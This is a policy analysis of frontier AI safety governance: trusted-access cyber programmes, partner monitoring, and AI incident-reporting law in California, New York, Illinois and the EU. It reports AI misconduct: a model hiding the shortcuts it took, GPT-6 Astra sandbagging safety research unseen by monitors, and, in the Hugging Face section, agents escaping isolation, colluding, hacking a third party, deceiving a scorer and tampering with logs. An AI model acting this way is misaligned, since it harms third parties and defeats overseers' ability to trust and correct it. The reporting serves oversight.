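Google DeepMind's framework has a threshold for AI that substantially speeds up AI research, and the company's October reports suggested it hadn't reached it. Decrypt reported that Google DeepMind had found no significant acceleration, and that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. In an interview published at the end of November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. These accounts may be compatible, since AI can contribute a lot without changing the overall rate of progress. But outsiders can't easily tell from them how close the company is to the point where its framework calls for a safety case before large-scale internal use.

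*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* describes a Google training run that accidentally penalised a model for discussing shortcuts in its written reasoning. The model then mentioned shortcuts less, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. An assessment that relied on reading the model's reasoning would have made it look safer than it was. Google also reported that Gemini 4 Argon itself didn't sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to do so.

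OpenAI found a related problem in GPT-6 Astra, a model its own researchers were using. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, from November, it reported that the model did worse work on some safety research without saying so. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI described the work as safety research and about 16% when OpenAI described it as improving capabilities. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this. Developers increasingly use their models to help build safeguards and assess risk, so a weakness like this could affect the evidence behind a release decision.

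OpenAI also publishes figures on how much research its agents do. In October, the agents completed an estimated 46% of assigned tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. These figures are hard to compare with the company's framework. In the 2025 version, AI self-improvement reaches the Critical level if a model can do the work of a superhuman research scientist, or if each new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress. Two companies progressing at the same rate could therefore have quite different duties under their own policies.

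### The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers

Outside evaluators depend on a company's staff to explain what the data mean and point out what is missing. The rules for these conversations can be uncertain, as a dispute at OpenAI showed. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI announced on 9 October 2026 that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

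The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The researchers wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the firings had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

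Public evidence doesn't show who is right. A company has good reasons to control who shares information about unreleased models, because that information could help competitors or attackers, and even an employee whose job includes talking to an evaluator can share too much. But if the limits on sharing are unclear, staff may decide it is safest to tell evaluators only what management has already approved. Evaluators would then get little more than the company's own account of its models.

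The whistleblower protections in California's SB 53 don't extend to reports to an outside evaluator such as METR. Anthropic promises in its policy to protect staff from retaliation when they report violations internally, and says non-disparagement agreements can't prevent them from raising safety concerns. The policy doesn't give them a right to share confidential information with an outside evaluator on their own initiative.

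## What may partners do with the model, and who watches them?

Partners may use restricted models for most kinds of security work, including simulated attacks, on systems they own or have permission to test. They usually may not share access. The developer's automated systems monitor most of this use, but some trusted customers have an exemption under which the developer stores nothing. Nearly all these rules come from contracts, because the AI laws of California, New York, Illinois and the EU don't specify how a developer must vet or monitor partners.

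Suppose a bank wants Claude Mythos 5.2 for its red team, the employees who attack the bank's own systems to find weaknesses before criminals do. The bank would apply through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which has covered Mythos models since October. The table shows what happens at each stage.

| Stage | What it involves | Required by |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The bank proves its identity and describes its security work | Neither law nor contract, but Anthropic won't grant access without it |
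| Security checks | The bank attests that it has certain protections | Contract |
| Permitted uses | The red team tests only systems it has permission to test | Contract, and criminal law bans unauthorised break-ins |
| Logging and review | Anthropic stores prompts and outputs and may read flagged ones | Contract |
| Finding a flaw in someone else's software | The bank decides whether to tell the maintainer | Neither, under the published terms |
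| Loss of access | Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access after a violation | Contract |

The law can still require the developer to take some of these steps. California requires a large developer to follow its own safety framework, so a developer that promises in its framework to vet or monitor partners breaks state law if it doesn't. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to reduce systemic risks. Monitoring partners is an obvious way to do that, but the act doesn't set a period for keeping logs.

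### How the bank gets access

An administrator applies on the bank's behalf and gives its legal name, address and registration number. The bank must name its red team's lead and show that it has a serious security programme, for example with a current security certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year. It must also provide evidence of the team's skill, such as professional certifications or a redacted test report. Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks, but high demand has slowed reviews.

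The bank must also attest that it has phishing-resistant logins, company-controlled devices, background checks and limits on which outside servers its machines can contact. It must replace its API keys (the codes that let its software use the model) at least every seven days. This limits how long an outsider could use a leaked key, as happened with Mythos Preview in April.

Limits on outside connections could also contain an agent that goes beyond its task, as Mythos 5 did when it acted against real internet targets during a UK government test. But Anthropic doesn't require these limits for its lowest access tier, which includes the same Mythos models.

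Anthropic can enforce some of these rules through its software. For example, if the bank gives too many people access, all its workspaces lose access until it is back under the limit. Anthropic can't tell from its own servers whether the bank has run background checks, and its guide to the programme doesn't mention inspections.

The bank would be applying for the middle of Anthropic's three tiers. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, now called Daybreak, has two.

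| Tier | Who can apply | Typical work | Published user limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking flaws | None by default |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations | Penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | 75 |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations | Attack tests on critical systems such as power grids | 25 |
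| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Reviewing code, analysing malware, checking patches | None |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced security assessments, controlled vulnerability research | None |

The US government helps Anthropic review every application for Specialized Access, but Anthropic doesn't mention government involvement in the other two tiers. Anthropic moved Glasswing members into Specialized Access in October. It's unclear whether that tier's 25-user limit applies to companies as large as Google.

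Anthropic chose the first Glasswing partners, but an independent researcher with a personal subscription can now apply for Defense Access to use Mythos 5.2. OpenAI gives individuals less access. According to its guide, those with Daybreak Blue get fewer refusals on some models, such as GPT-6 Sol, but not on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. Even an organisation with Daybreak Red needs separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber.

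Individuals must be adults with a paid plan and a physical security key. OpenAI checks their account security continuously and can withdraw approval if they turn off the required protections. For GPT-6 Cyber, an organisation's requests must also come from an approved internet address, so a key stolen from the organisation is much less useful to an outsider.

### Which safeguards come off

The first Glasswing partners faced almost no automatic blocking of cyber requests. According to its system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic used probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to look for three kinds of use:

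- prohibited use, such as developing computer worms, which is rarely innocent
- high-risk dual use, such as writing exploits, which has some legitimate purposes but could cause serious harm
- ordinary dual use, such as looking for vulnerabilities, which is often harmless.

The probes recorded all three kinds but blocked none, because the partners were few and vetted. Anthropic planned to block the first kind and much of the second in models for general release.

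Every current tier bans mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion and election interference. Vetting for security work doesn't lift the biology safeguards, because life sciences researchers have a separate programme. Anthropic warns that its classifiers may still block some permitted work.

In May, OpenAI published examples of how its access levels differed. A user asked for a working exploit for a known flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. Standard GPT-5.5 refused, but the version for verified defenders wrote the exploit and set up a vulnerable server to test it on. When the user then asked it to run the exploit against a live website, the defenders' version refused. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive version, built the attack and tested it on the local server.

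Daybreak Red customers now get a later version, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which refuses fewer requests and which OpenAI also trained to be better at finding unknown flaws and combining exploits.

#### Is use limited to defence?

Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to defensive cybersecurity, but its Red Team Access now explicitly covers offensive tools and exploits. OpenAI still describes Daybreak as a programme for defensive work, though its Red tier allows much the same activities. In practice, both companies now allow an attack if the system's owner has agreed to it.

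This rule is reasonable because a tester often has to attack a system to find out whether its defences work. But the model usually can't verify that the owner has agreed. In OpenAI's example about the live website, the prompt included no evidence that the user had permission to attack it. The developer therefore depends heavily on vetting users beforehand and noticing misuse afterwards.

### Can the bank share its access?

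The bank can add people to its Red Team Access only if they belong to the team named in its application and meet the security requirements. If it hires an outside testing firm, that firm should submit its own application. The rules are less clear about an individual contractor who works within the bank's own team.

Approval covers work on the bank's own code, products and infrastructure. A security firm that wants to use a Mythos model for its clients needs separate approval for each service, and a company officer has to sign off. Anthropic treats three kinds of client access differently:

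- Managed service: the firm's staff use the model and review the results, and the client gets only the finished work. Anthropic accepts applications.
- Constrained product: clients use a defensive tool but can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic accepts applications, and the firm must allow data retention.
- Unconstrained product: clients can, for example, write their own prompts. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications.

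OpenAI bars Daybreak customers from reselling access, building it into products or extending it to clients. It directs companies that want to serve their own customers to a separate partner programme.

Organisations can benefit from a restricted model without joining a trusted-access programme. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* describes partners' security tools that bring Mythos 5 to hospitals, banks and utilities. Anthropic's own tool, Claude Security, returns only certain results, such as a flaw or a suggested patch. It refuses requests to steal data, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits*. When organisations use the model through such tools, these limits matter more than vetting.

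### How monitoring works

When the bank's red team sends a prompt, classifiers check the exchange straight away and may block it. Automated systems then search the stored prompts and outputs for patterns across requests, and approved reviewers may read anything the systems flag.

Anthropic's *Covered Models* explains that the company deletes unflagged material after 30 days but can keep flagged material for longer. An attacker might therefore avoid detection by spreading attempts over several months, if no single attempt looked suspicious.

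Red teams are especially hard to monitor. Their job is to imitate criminals, so a classifier that flags the writing of exploits will flag much of their legitimate work. A human reviewer can look at the context, but may have to ask the organisation being tested, such as a bank, whether it authorised the test. Anthropic and OpenAI don't appear to have published how often their systems flag vetted users or how many of those flags turn out to involve misuse.

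### What if a partner can't let the developer keep its data?

Banks, law firms and drug companies have strict rules about who may see their data. Many such customers had agreements for zero data retention, under which the developer stores neither prompts nor outputs. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* noted in June that Anthropic's 30-day retention rule overrode those agreements for its new models, and that customers could not opt out.

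CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that Anthropic dropped the requirement within three months. The company developed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with more than 100 customers, some of whom wanted their own trained staff to review sensitive material. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a competing system called Private Safety Processing.

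| Arrangement | Where the data is kept | Can it detect patterns across requests? | Who can read flagged exchanges? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's default, direct access | With Anthropic | Yes | Anthropic's approved reviewers |
| Anthropic's temporary exemption | Nowhere | Not from stored prompts | Nobody at Anthropic |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | In the customer's cloud storage | Yes | The customer |
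| Private Safety Processing | With the customer, or encrypted at OpenAI | Yes | The customer, unless it chooses to share them |

The two new systems differ in what the developer learns. OpenAI receives the type and severity of a suspected problem and can use this information to decide whether to act against an account. In its announcement, Anthropic mentions alerts to the customer but no similar alerts to itself.

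Anthropic's approach makes sense if a criminal has stolen an employee's login, because the customer wants to stop the attack. It works less well if the customer is misusing the model, since the customer would be investigating itself. With OpenAI's signal, someone outside the customer's organisation knows there may be a problem. But a severity rating can't show whether a red team had permission to run a test, so OpenAI may have to rely on the customer to explain.

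OpenAI already requires organisations that use GPT-6 Cyber with zero data retention to set up its Private Safety Processing system first. Anthropic's system was still not generally available in early December, so eligible customers can use the temporary exemption for Mythos 5.2 unless Anthropic withdraws it. As a result, some of the people whose models have the fewest safeguards are also monitored the least.

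The law does require OpenAI to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the authorities, so the company keeps flagged images for manual review even when a customer has zero data retention.

### How cloud access divides the work

If the bank uses a Mythos model through a cloud company, Anthropic still decides whether to approve it, but the monitoring varies by platform.

By default, the verification programme requires people to review automated flags, but Anthropic can't yet arrange this on Amazon Bedrock. It therefore admits Bedrock customers only if they are exempt from data retention. This is rather odd, because a gap in monitoring has limited the programme on Bedrock to customers whose prompts nobody stores. Anthropic plans to admit other Bedrock customers once they can use Enterprise Frontier Safeguards.

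On Google's cloud, data from ordinary Fable customers stays with Google, but security users in the verification programme must turn on data sharing with Anthropic and accept an extra safety agreement. On Microsoft Foundry, Anthropic runs the Mythos models itself, so the monitoring is closer to that for direct customers.

OpenAI also offers Daybreak models through Bedrock, though its guide doesn't explain who reviews suspicious use there. In April, OpenAI was wary of such arrangements because it could see less directly who was using the model and why, according to Botcrawl's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access for Cyber With GPT-5.4-Cyber for Verified Defenders*.

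### What must a partner do when it finds a flaw?

Suppose the bank's red team finds a serious flaw in a free code library that thousands of other companies use. The bank can patch its own copy, but the other companies stay exposed until the library's maintainers learn about the flaw and release a fix.

The early Glasswing agreements made it harder for partners to share their cybersecurity findings. *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (Babu, 2026) reports that the agreements included confidentiality terms. Anthropic said partners had requested these terms because they were worried about sensitive findings and about becoming targets. American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings* reports that smaller banks outside the programme depended on members such as JPMorganChase to warn them about flaws in shared software. Representative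 Josh Gottheimer objected that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others".

In May Anthropic began telling partners they could share findings with maintainers, regulators, other companies and the public if they followed responsible-disclosure norms. These norms normally mean telling the maintainer privately and allowing time for a fix before publishing details. The change lets partners report flaws but doesn't appear to require it. The current access terms also allow coordinated disclosure. The state AI laws and the EU AI Act set no deadline for partners to report ordinary flaws, though other laws, such as those on product security or banking, may set one in particular cases.

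#### Anthropic's own deadlines

Anthropic has much clearer rules for flaws it finds itself. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* replaces the current 90-day deadline with shorter ones for reports sent from 1 January 2027. Anthropic will then aim to share details of critical and high-severity flaws after 30 days and of others after 45, or once a patch is out if that is sooner.

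For example, if Anthropic reports a critical flaw on 4 January and gets no reply by 19 January, it will aim to involve an outside coordinator. It will share details with defenders on 3 February even if there is no patch. If the maintainer releases a patch on 20 January, Anthropic will generally wait until 19 February to publish the full technical details, to give users time to install it. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for another 14 days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the target is seven days.

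Shorter deadlines put pressure on maintainers, many of whom are volunteers, and could expose users if no patch is ready. But waiting is also becoming riskier, because attackers with similar models may find the same flaws. Anthropic tries to agree with maintainers on a manageable pace before sending them many reports.

### What is known about results and compliance

Anthropic publishes figures on the flaws it finds in open-source software. By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of 680 projects and knew of patches for 629 of the flaws, or about 12%. On 22 May, the figures were 1,596 reports and 97 patches, or 6%, according to a security mailing-list message archived by Openwall (2026). The share with a known patch has doubled, but the number without one has grown from about 1,500 to almost 4,500.

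Outside security firms confirmed about 94% of the findings they checked, which is good evidence that Claude models find real flaws. However, the firms had checked only 6,376 of almost 38,000 candidates. Nearly two-thirds of the reports went to maintainers without such a check, and some may be false alarms.

The figures have also needed correction. VulnCheck, a company that tracks software vulnerabilities, found that an earlier version of Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, while the detailed ledger listed only 202. In November, Anthropic lowered three other totals after finding many duplicates, according to its *About this dashboard*.

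These numbers cover only Anthropic's own searches. Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by June, but when Anthropic announced that figure, it didn't say how many the partners had reported to maintainers or fixed. It acknowledged that checking, reporting and patching flaws had become the bottleneck.

Much less is known about whether partners follow the rules. Anthropic can withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees a violation, and a rejected applicant can reapply after seven days. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have published how many applicants it has rejected or how many partners it has suspended for misuse.

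OpenAI has disclosed one group of removals, which resulted from a technical problem with its own identity checks. It removed access from the affected individual Daybreak Blue accounts and asked the users to apply again. OpenAI apologised but did not say how many accounts were affected or what the checks had missed.

The original Glasswing contracts also appear to be secret, and Anthropic did not name the roughly 150 organisations it added in June. SecurityWeek reported that some of them, including the security company Dragos and the telecommunications company BT, later announced that they had joined. Outsiders therefore can't compare what partners do with what the contracts say, and they don't know who many of the partners are.

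## Which incidents must be reported, by whom and to whom?

Developers must report certain serious incidents, whether the model is available to the public, shared with partners or used only internally. Under the US state laws, this duty usually begins only after somebody has been hurt. The EU's rules cover more kinds of incident, including cyberattacks that injure nobody, but only for models that the AI Act covers. Partners have no duty to report under the state laws or the EU's Code of Practice, although other laws or their contracts may require it.

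### California's four kinds of incident

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Weights: someone gets unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- Catastrophic harm: a catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- Loss of control: someone dies or suffers bodily injury because of a loss of control of a frontier model.
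- Deception: a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit it.

Catastrophic harm has the same thresholds as catastrophic risk does in the act. A single incident must cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, and have one of the listed causes, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Damage to intangible property counts, probably including data, but a fall in a company's share price doesn't.

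Only the deception category requires no actual harm. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, amendments to the bill narrowed some of the other categories to incidents that result in harm. So if a hostile government copied the weights of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic wouldn't have to report the theft as a critical safety incident until somebody was injured. This is strange because a developer can't take stolen weights back, and the state could help most before anyone uses them.

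A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If it discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The 24-hour rule applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents, so a developer that knew a thief was about to use stolen weights in an attack would usually have no duty under this rule before the first injury.

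The report can be short. The state's form has fields for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident was associated with internal use. Members of the public can use the same channel, so a partner's employee could report voluntarily. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

SB 53 has a second definition of a critical safety incident in its chapter on whistleblowers. Under that definition, unauthorised access to weights counts if it damages property, even if nobody is hurt. The definition helps determine which employees the act protects and doesn't widen what a developer must report.

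### Faster deadlines in New York and Illinois

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same four kinds of incident, and so does the Illinois General Assembly's act. Both states give developers much less time to report them than California does.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027 | Since August 2025 |
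| What counts | Four kinds of incident | Same as California | Same as California | Serious breaches, deaths and other serious harm |
| Normal deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| What starts the clock | Discovering the incident | Deciding that an incident has occurred, or having enough facts to reasonably believe it | Having enough facts to reasonably believe it | Learning that the model was involved |
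| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| Imminent risk to life | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | Same as California | Same as California | No separate rule |

When the reporting period starts may matter more than how long it lasts. In California, a developer could investigate a suspicious event for a month and then argue that it discovered the incident only when the investigation ended. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) makes that argument harder, because the 72 hours begin once the developer has learned enough to reasonably believe an incident occurred, even if it hasn't reached a formal conclusion. Illinois has the same test.

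A developer with 72 hours to report an incident will often know little about what happened. All three states let it amend its first report, so it can file an early, incomplete one. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* advises developers to build a detection and reporting process that can meet the short deadlines.

Because the definitions are identical, though, New York and Illinois will mostly get the same reports as California, only sooner. An event outside the four defined kinds is not a reportable incident in any of the three states.

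### The EU's staged deadlines

Article 55 of the AI Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which Anthropic and OpenAI have signed, turns this into four deadlines:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights
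- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights.

The developer must report harm only if the model's involvement led to it, directly or indirectly, or is reasonably suspected of having done so. The first report covers the harm, the victims, the chain of events and the developer's response. The developer must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident, and a final report with an analysis of the cause within 60 days after that.

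Under the Code, developers must also look for incidents by checking sources such as police reports, news coverage and social media, and must tell users about any direct channels for reporting problems. The state acts don't require this, so a developer under those acts that monitors its partners badly will have fewer incidents to report.

The five-day category may be open to dispute. Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident by its results: death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights duties, or serious harm to property or the environment. It doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches, and under the Code, the Act's definitions prevail over the Code's own. A developer could therefore argue that a break-in with no further harm isn't legally a serious incident. This argument is weaker for a company that signed the Code, because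 it promised to report such breaches.

The Commission has published a form that any provider can use to show compliance with Article 55, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*.

Article 73 sets a separate reporting duty for providers of high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes it as an early-warning system for market surveillance authorities. The duty will rarely affect partners that only use a frontier model to search for software flaws. But a partner that built its own high-risk system on the model, such as one for deciding who gets a loan, could have to report incidents itself once those postponed rules apply.

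### The unauthorised use of Mythos Preview in April

The contractors who used Mythos Preview without permission in April 2026 reportedly reached it through a contractor's computing environment. Their key let them send requests to the model but didn't give them its weights. Nobody is known to have been hurt.

Anthropic almost certainly had no duty to report this to California. The weights category requires an injury and access to the weights themselves, which SB 53 defines as numerical parameters. The user receives only the output, though someone might argue that every request makes use of the weights. The loss-of-control category also requires an injury. The deception category concerns a model that deceives its developer, whereas here people got around the controls. The answer would have been the same in New York and Illinois if their laws had been in force.

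The EU's Code probably didn't require a report either, even if the AI Act covered Mythos Preview in April. The five-day deadline applies when a model's involvement leads to a serious cybersecurity breach, but here a security failure led to the use of the model. The Code explicitly covers stolen weights even though the security failure comes first, but it makes no such exception for stolen keys.

The April event better fits the Code's definition of a near miss, a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Near misses have no reporting deadline, but a developer may have to include data on them when it later reports a related incident. It must also update its Model Report, the risk document it gives the AI Office, if a near miss seriously undermines its case that the model's risks are acceptable. The developer only has to finish the update in "a reasonable amount of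 time", and the AI Office then gets the new version within five business days of its approval.

It therefore seems that no AI-specific rule clearly required Anthropic to tell any authority about two weeks of unauthorised access to a model it considered too dangerous to sell. The federal task force's demand for immediate incident reports came six months later and has no clear legal basis.

Keeping other people out is the main safeguard for a partner-only model, so unauthorised access means that the safeguard has failed. With a public model, an intruder gets little that a paying customer couldn't have. Leaving such events out of the reporting rules makes sense for public models, because criminals steal logins constantly and an office that received a report of every leaked key would struggle to notice the important ones. The current definitions make no allowance for this difference between public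 and partner-only models.

### The July intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they got online, exchanged messages and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find answers to their test or to get the scoring system to accept false ones. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a research model that OpenAI had never planned to release. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which had just gone on general sale, played a smaller part and copied some private evaluation data to a public page.

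Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruders reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence that they had tampered with public models, and its published software was clean. OpenAI (2026) added in an update to its first statement that models had used four accounts on four other services during the incident.

#### Was there enough harm?

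The intrusion met SB 53's causal test for catastrophic harm, since agents carried out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, but it was almost certainly too small to qualify. Nobody is known to have been injured, and rebuilding some servers and replacing credentials costs far less than $1 billion. OpenAI did lose control of its models in the ordinary sense, but SB 53's loss-of-control category also requires a death or an injury.

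The state official who told an August hearing that the attack fell below the reporting threshold was therefore right about the three categories that depend on harm.

#### Does California's exception for evaluations apply?

The deception category is harder because it doesn't require harm. The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated what the agents had done between 7 and 13 July. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents used the unapproved message channel in that period. Within four hours, they developed a general way to cheat on the test. They then spent days trying to trick the scorer into accepting it, and tried to tamper with logs.

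SB 53 excludes deception that occurs in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". The exception is about deceiving the developer, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. OpenAI could argue that the exception still applies because it had asked the models to attack software and had deliberately turned off the safeguards that would have stopped them. But the agents had a defined target inside an isolated environment that didn't include OpenAI's infrastructure or Hugging Face, and some wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was probably outside the task. If the exception covered everything a model did during any hacking test, it would exclude the setting where such behaviour is most likely to appear.

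Some of the behaviour also happened outside any evaluation, so an exception for evaluations can't cover it. OpenAI found that agents had begun leaving each other messages and reaching the internet during training in May and June.

OpenAI has better arguments on two other parts of the definition. First, the model must use deception to get around controls or monitoring. Fooling a scoring system may not qualify, because such a system measures performance, and breaking through a technical barrier isn't necessarily deceptive. Tampering with logs comes closer to meeting this requirement. Second, the behaviour must show a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI weakened its argument on this point by calling the incident a "warning shot" and evidence that agents can take dangerous actions that nobody directed.

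There is a reasonable but not conclusive case that the deception category applied. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reposts the start of the full report, states that three investigators worked at OpenAI for a total of six days and focused mostly on the week of the intrusion. Outsiders mainly have OpenAI's account of the earlier training runs and of the agents' attack on OpenAI's own network from 13 to 19 July, where independent evidence would help most.

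#### When did OpenAI discover it?

If the deception category did apply, the due date depends on what counts as discovery.

| Possible moment of discovery | Due in California | Due under a 72-hour rule |
|---|---|---|
| Late May: one team sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet | Mid-June | Around the end of May |
| 5 July: OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage that the agents caused | 20 July | 8 July |
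| 20 July: OpenAI connects its agents to Hugging Face | 4 August | 23 July |

The team that noticed the agents in May knew part of what was happening, but OpenAI says the leaders handling the July outage didn't know about the message board or its significance. SB 53 doesn't specify whether a company discovers an incident when one employee sees it or when somebody senior understands it. New York's reasonable belief test is clearer about how certain a developer must be, but it doesn't specify whose knowledge counts either. OpenAI says in its technical report that it plans to centralise its incident response, which should help the right people learn of such events sooner.

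The intrusion was harder to spot because it happened during internal use. According to the same technical report, the guardrails OpenAI uses in production would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe. If a partner's agents had done the same with those guardrails on, OpenAI would probably have known within hours. Although the legal definitions treat internal and partner use alike, a developer can only report incidents it notices.

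#### The answer under the EU's Code

The Code fits the July event much better than SB 53 does, because it expressly counts cyberattacks as serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, so an initial report would have been due by 25 July. The company's public post of 21 July announcing its involvement doesn't replace that report, which must go to the AI Office and cover points such as the chain of events and the measures the developer recommends to the authorities.

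OpenAI's main defence would be that the act doesn't cover a research model it never put on the market, but this wouldn't apply to GPT-5.6 Sol if that model was already on sale in the EU.

### When a partner's employee misuses the model

Suppose that in March 2027 a bank in New York has a Mythos model for testing its own defences. An employee uses the model to break into a medical-records company and steal patient files. The company spends $5 million on recovery, and nobody is injured.

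#### What the developer must report

The developer does not have to report the attack to California, New York or Illinois, because the damage is far too small and a person directed the attack. In the EU, the developer would probably have five days to report after learning that its model was involved, if the act covers the model and the breach is serious. The next table changes the facts to show where the rules differ.

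| Event | California, New York and Illinois | EU Code, if the act covers the model |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider uses a stolen login, with no known harm | No report | Probably no report |
| An employee steals another company's data, costing it $5 million | No report | 5 days, if the breach is serious |
| An employee's attack on a hospital leads to one death | Probably no report | 5 days if the breach is serious, otherwise 10 |
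| A thief copies the weights but hasn't used them | No report | 5 days |
| In ordinary use, a model secretly disables the developer's monitoring | Report, if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | No fixed deadline, unless this causes a serious breach or other listed harm |
| An agent acting alone causes $2 billion of damage in a cyberattack | Report | 5 days, or 2 if it irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure |

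The state definitions are so narrow that a frontier model could help someone kill a patient without its developer having to report it to the state. In the hospital example, the employee didn't touch the weights and the model followed instructions, so the incident fits neither the weights category nor loss of control. One death is also far below the threshold for catastrophic harm.

#### What the bank must report

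The bank isn't the model's developer, so the state AI laws don't require it to report anything. It may have duties under financial and cybersecurity rules, but these mostly concern damage to the bank's own systems. In 2025, US rules required a bank to notify its federal regulator within 36 hours of determining that a computer-security incident had seriously disrupted its operations or was likely to. A listed company had to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging it material to investors.

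Neither rule clearly applies if the employee attacks somebody else and the bank's own systems keep working. If the employee instead used the model to steal the bank's customer records, the bank would be much more likely to have to report it. Its report would describe a data theft and might not mention the AI model.

EU financial firms have similar duties. Mondaq's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* explains that they must report major IT incidents under the Digital Operational Resilience Act. An incident with one of their high-risk AI systems requires a further report under the AI Act only if it involves fundamental rights, as a discriminatory loan decision would. A branch in Frankfurt would therefore report a serious failure of its systems to its financial regulator, while the developer would report to the AI Office about the model. No rule described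 here requires either of them to send the other a copy of its report.

#### What depends on the contract

The contract between the bank and the developer determines whether the bank must tell the developer about the misuse. If the bank says nothing, AI authorities might never hear of it, because the developer's reporting deadline starts only when the developer learns of the incident.

Anthropic might notice the attack on its own through its default monitoring, but this is less likely if the bank is exempt from data retention or if only the bank receives alerts. If the bank uses a cloud company, that company may hold the logs without having the developer's duty to report.

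Missing records would also weaken any later report. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the Commission wants providers to track information continuously because signs of a developing incident are often scattered and easily lost before the provider knows anything has happened. Deleting prompts straight away protects the bank's confidential data but removes much of the evidence a developer would need to explain the cause of an incident.

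### What victims and the public learn

None of the AI incident rules requires a developer to notify people harmed by its model, though data breach laws may in some cases. When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, it had already reported the attack to law enforcement but didn't know whose model was responsible. OpenAI's monitoring didn't detect the agents until three days later. Commercial models refused to analyse the attack records because their safeguards couldn't distinguish a victim from an attacker, so Hugging Face used a freely available Chinese model. OpenAI added the company to its trusted-access programme only afterwards.

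Incident reports in all three states are exempt from public records laws. California and Illinois may share them with other parts of government, but must first seriously consider risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. New York may also share its reports, which stay exempt when another agency has them. The EU's Code requires signatories to keep incident records for at least five years but doesn't require them to publish their reports.

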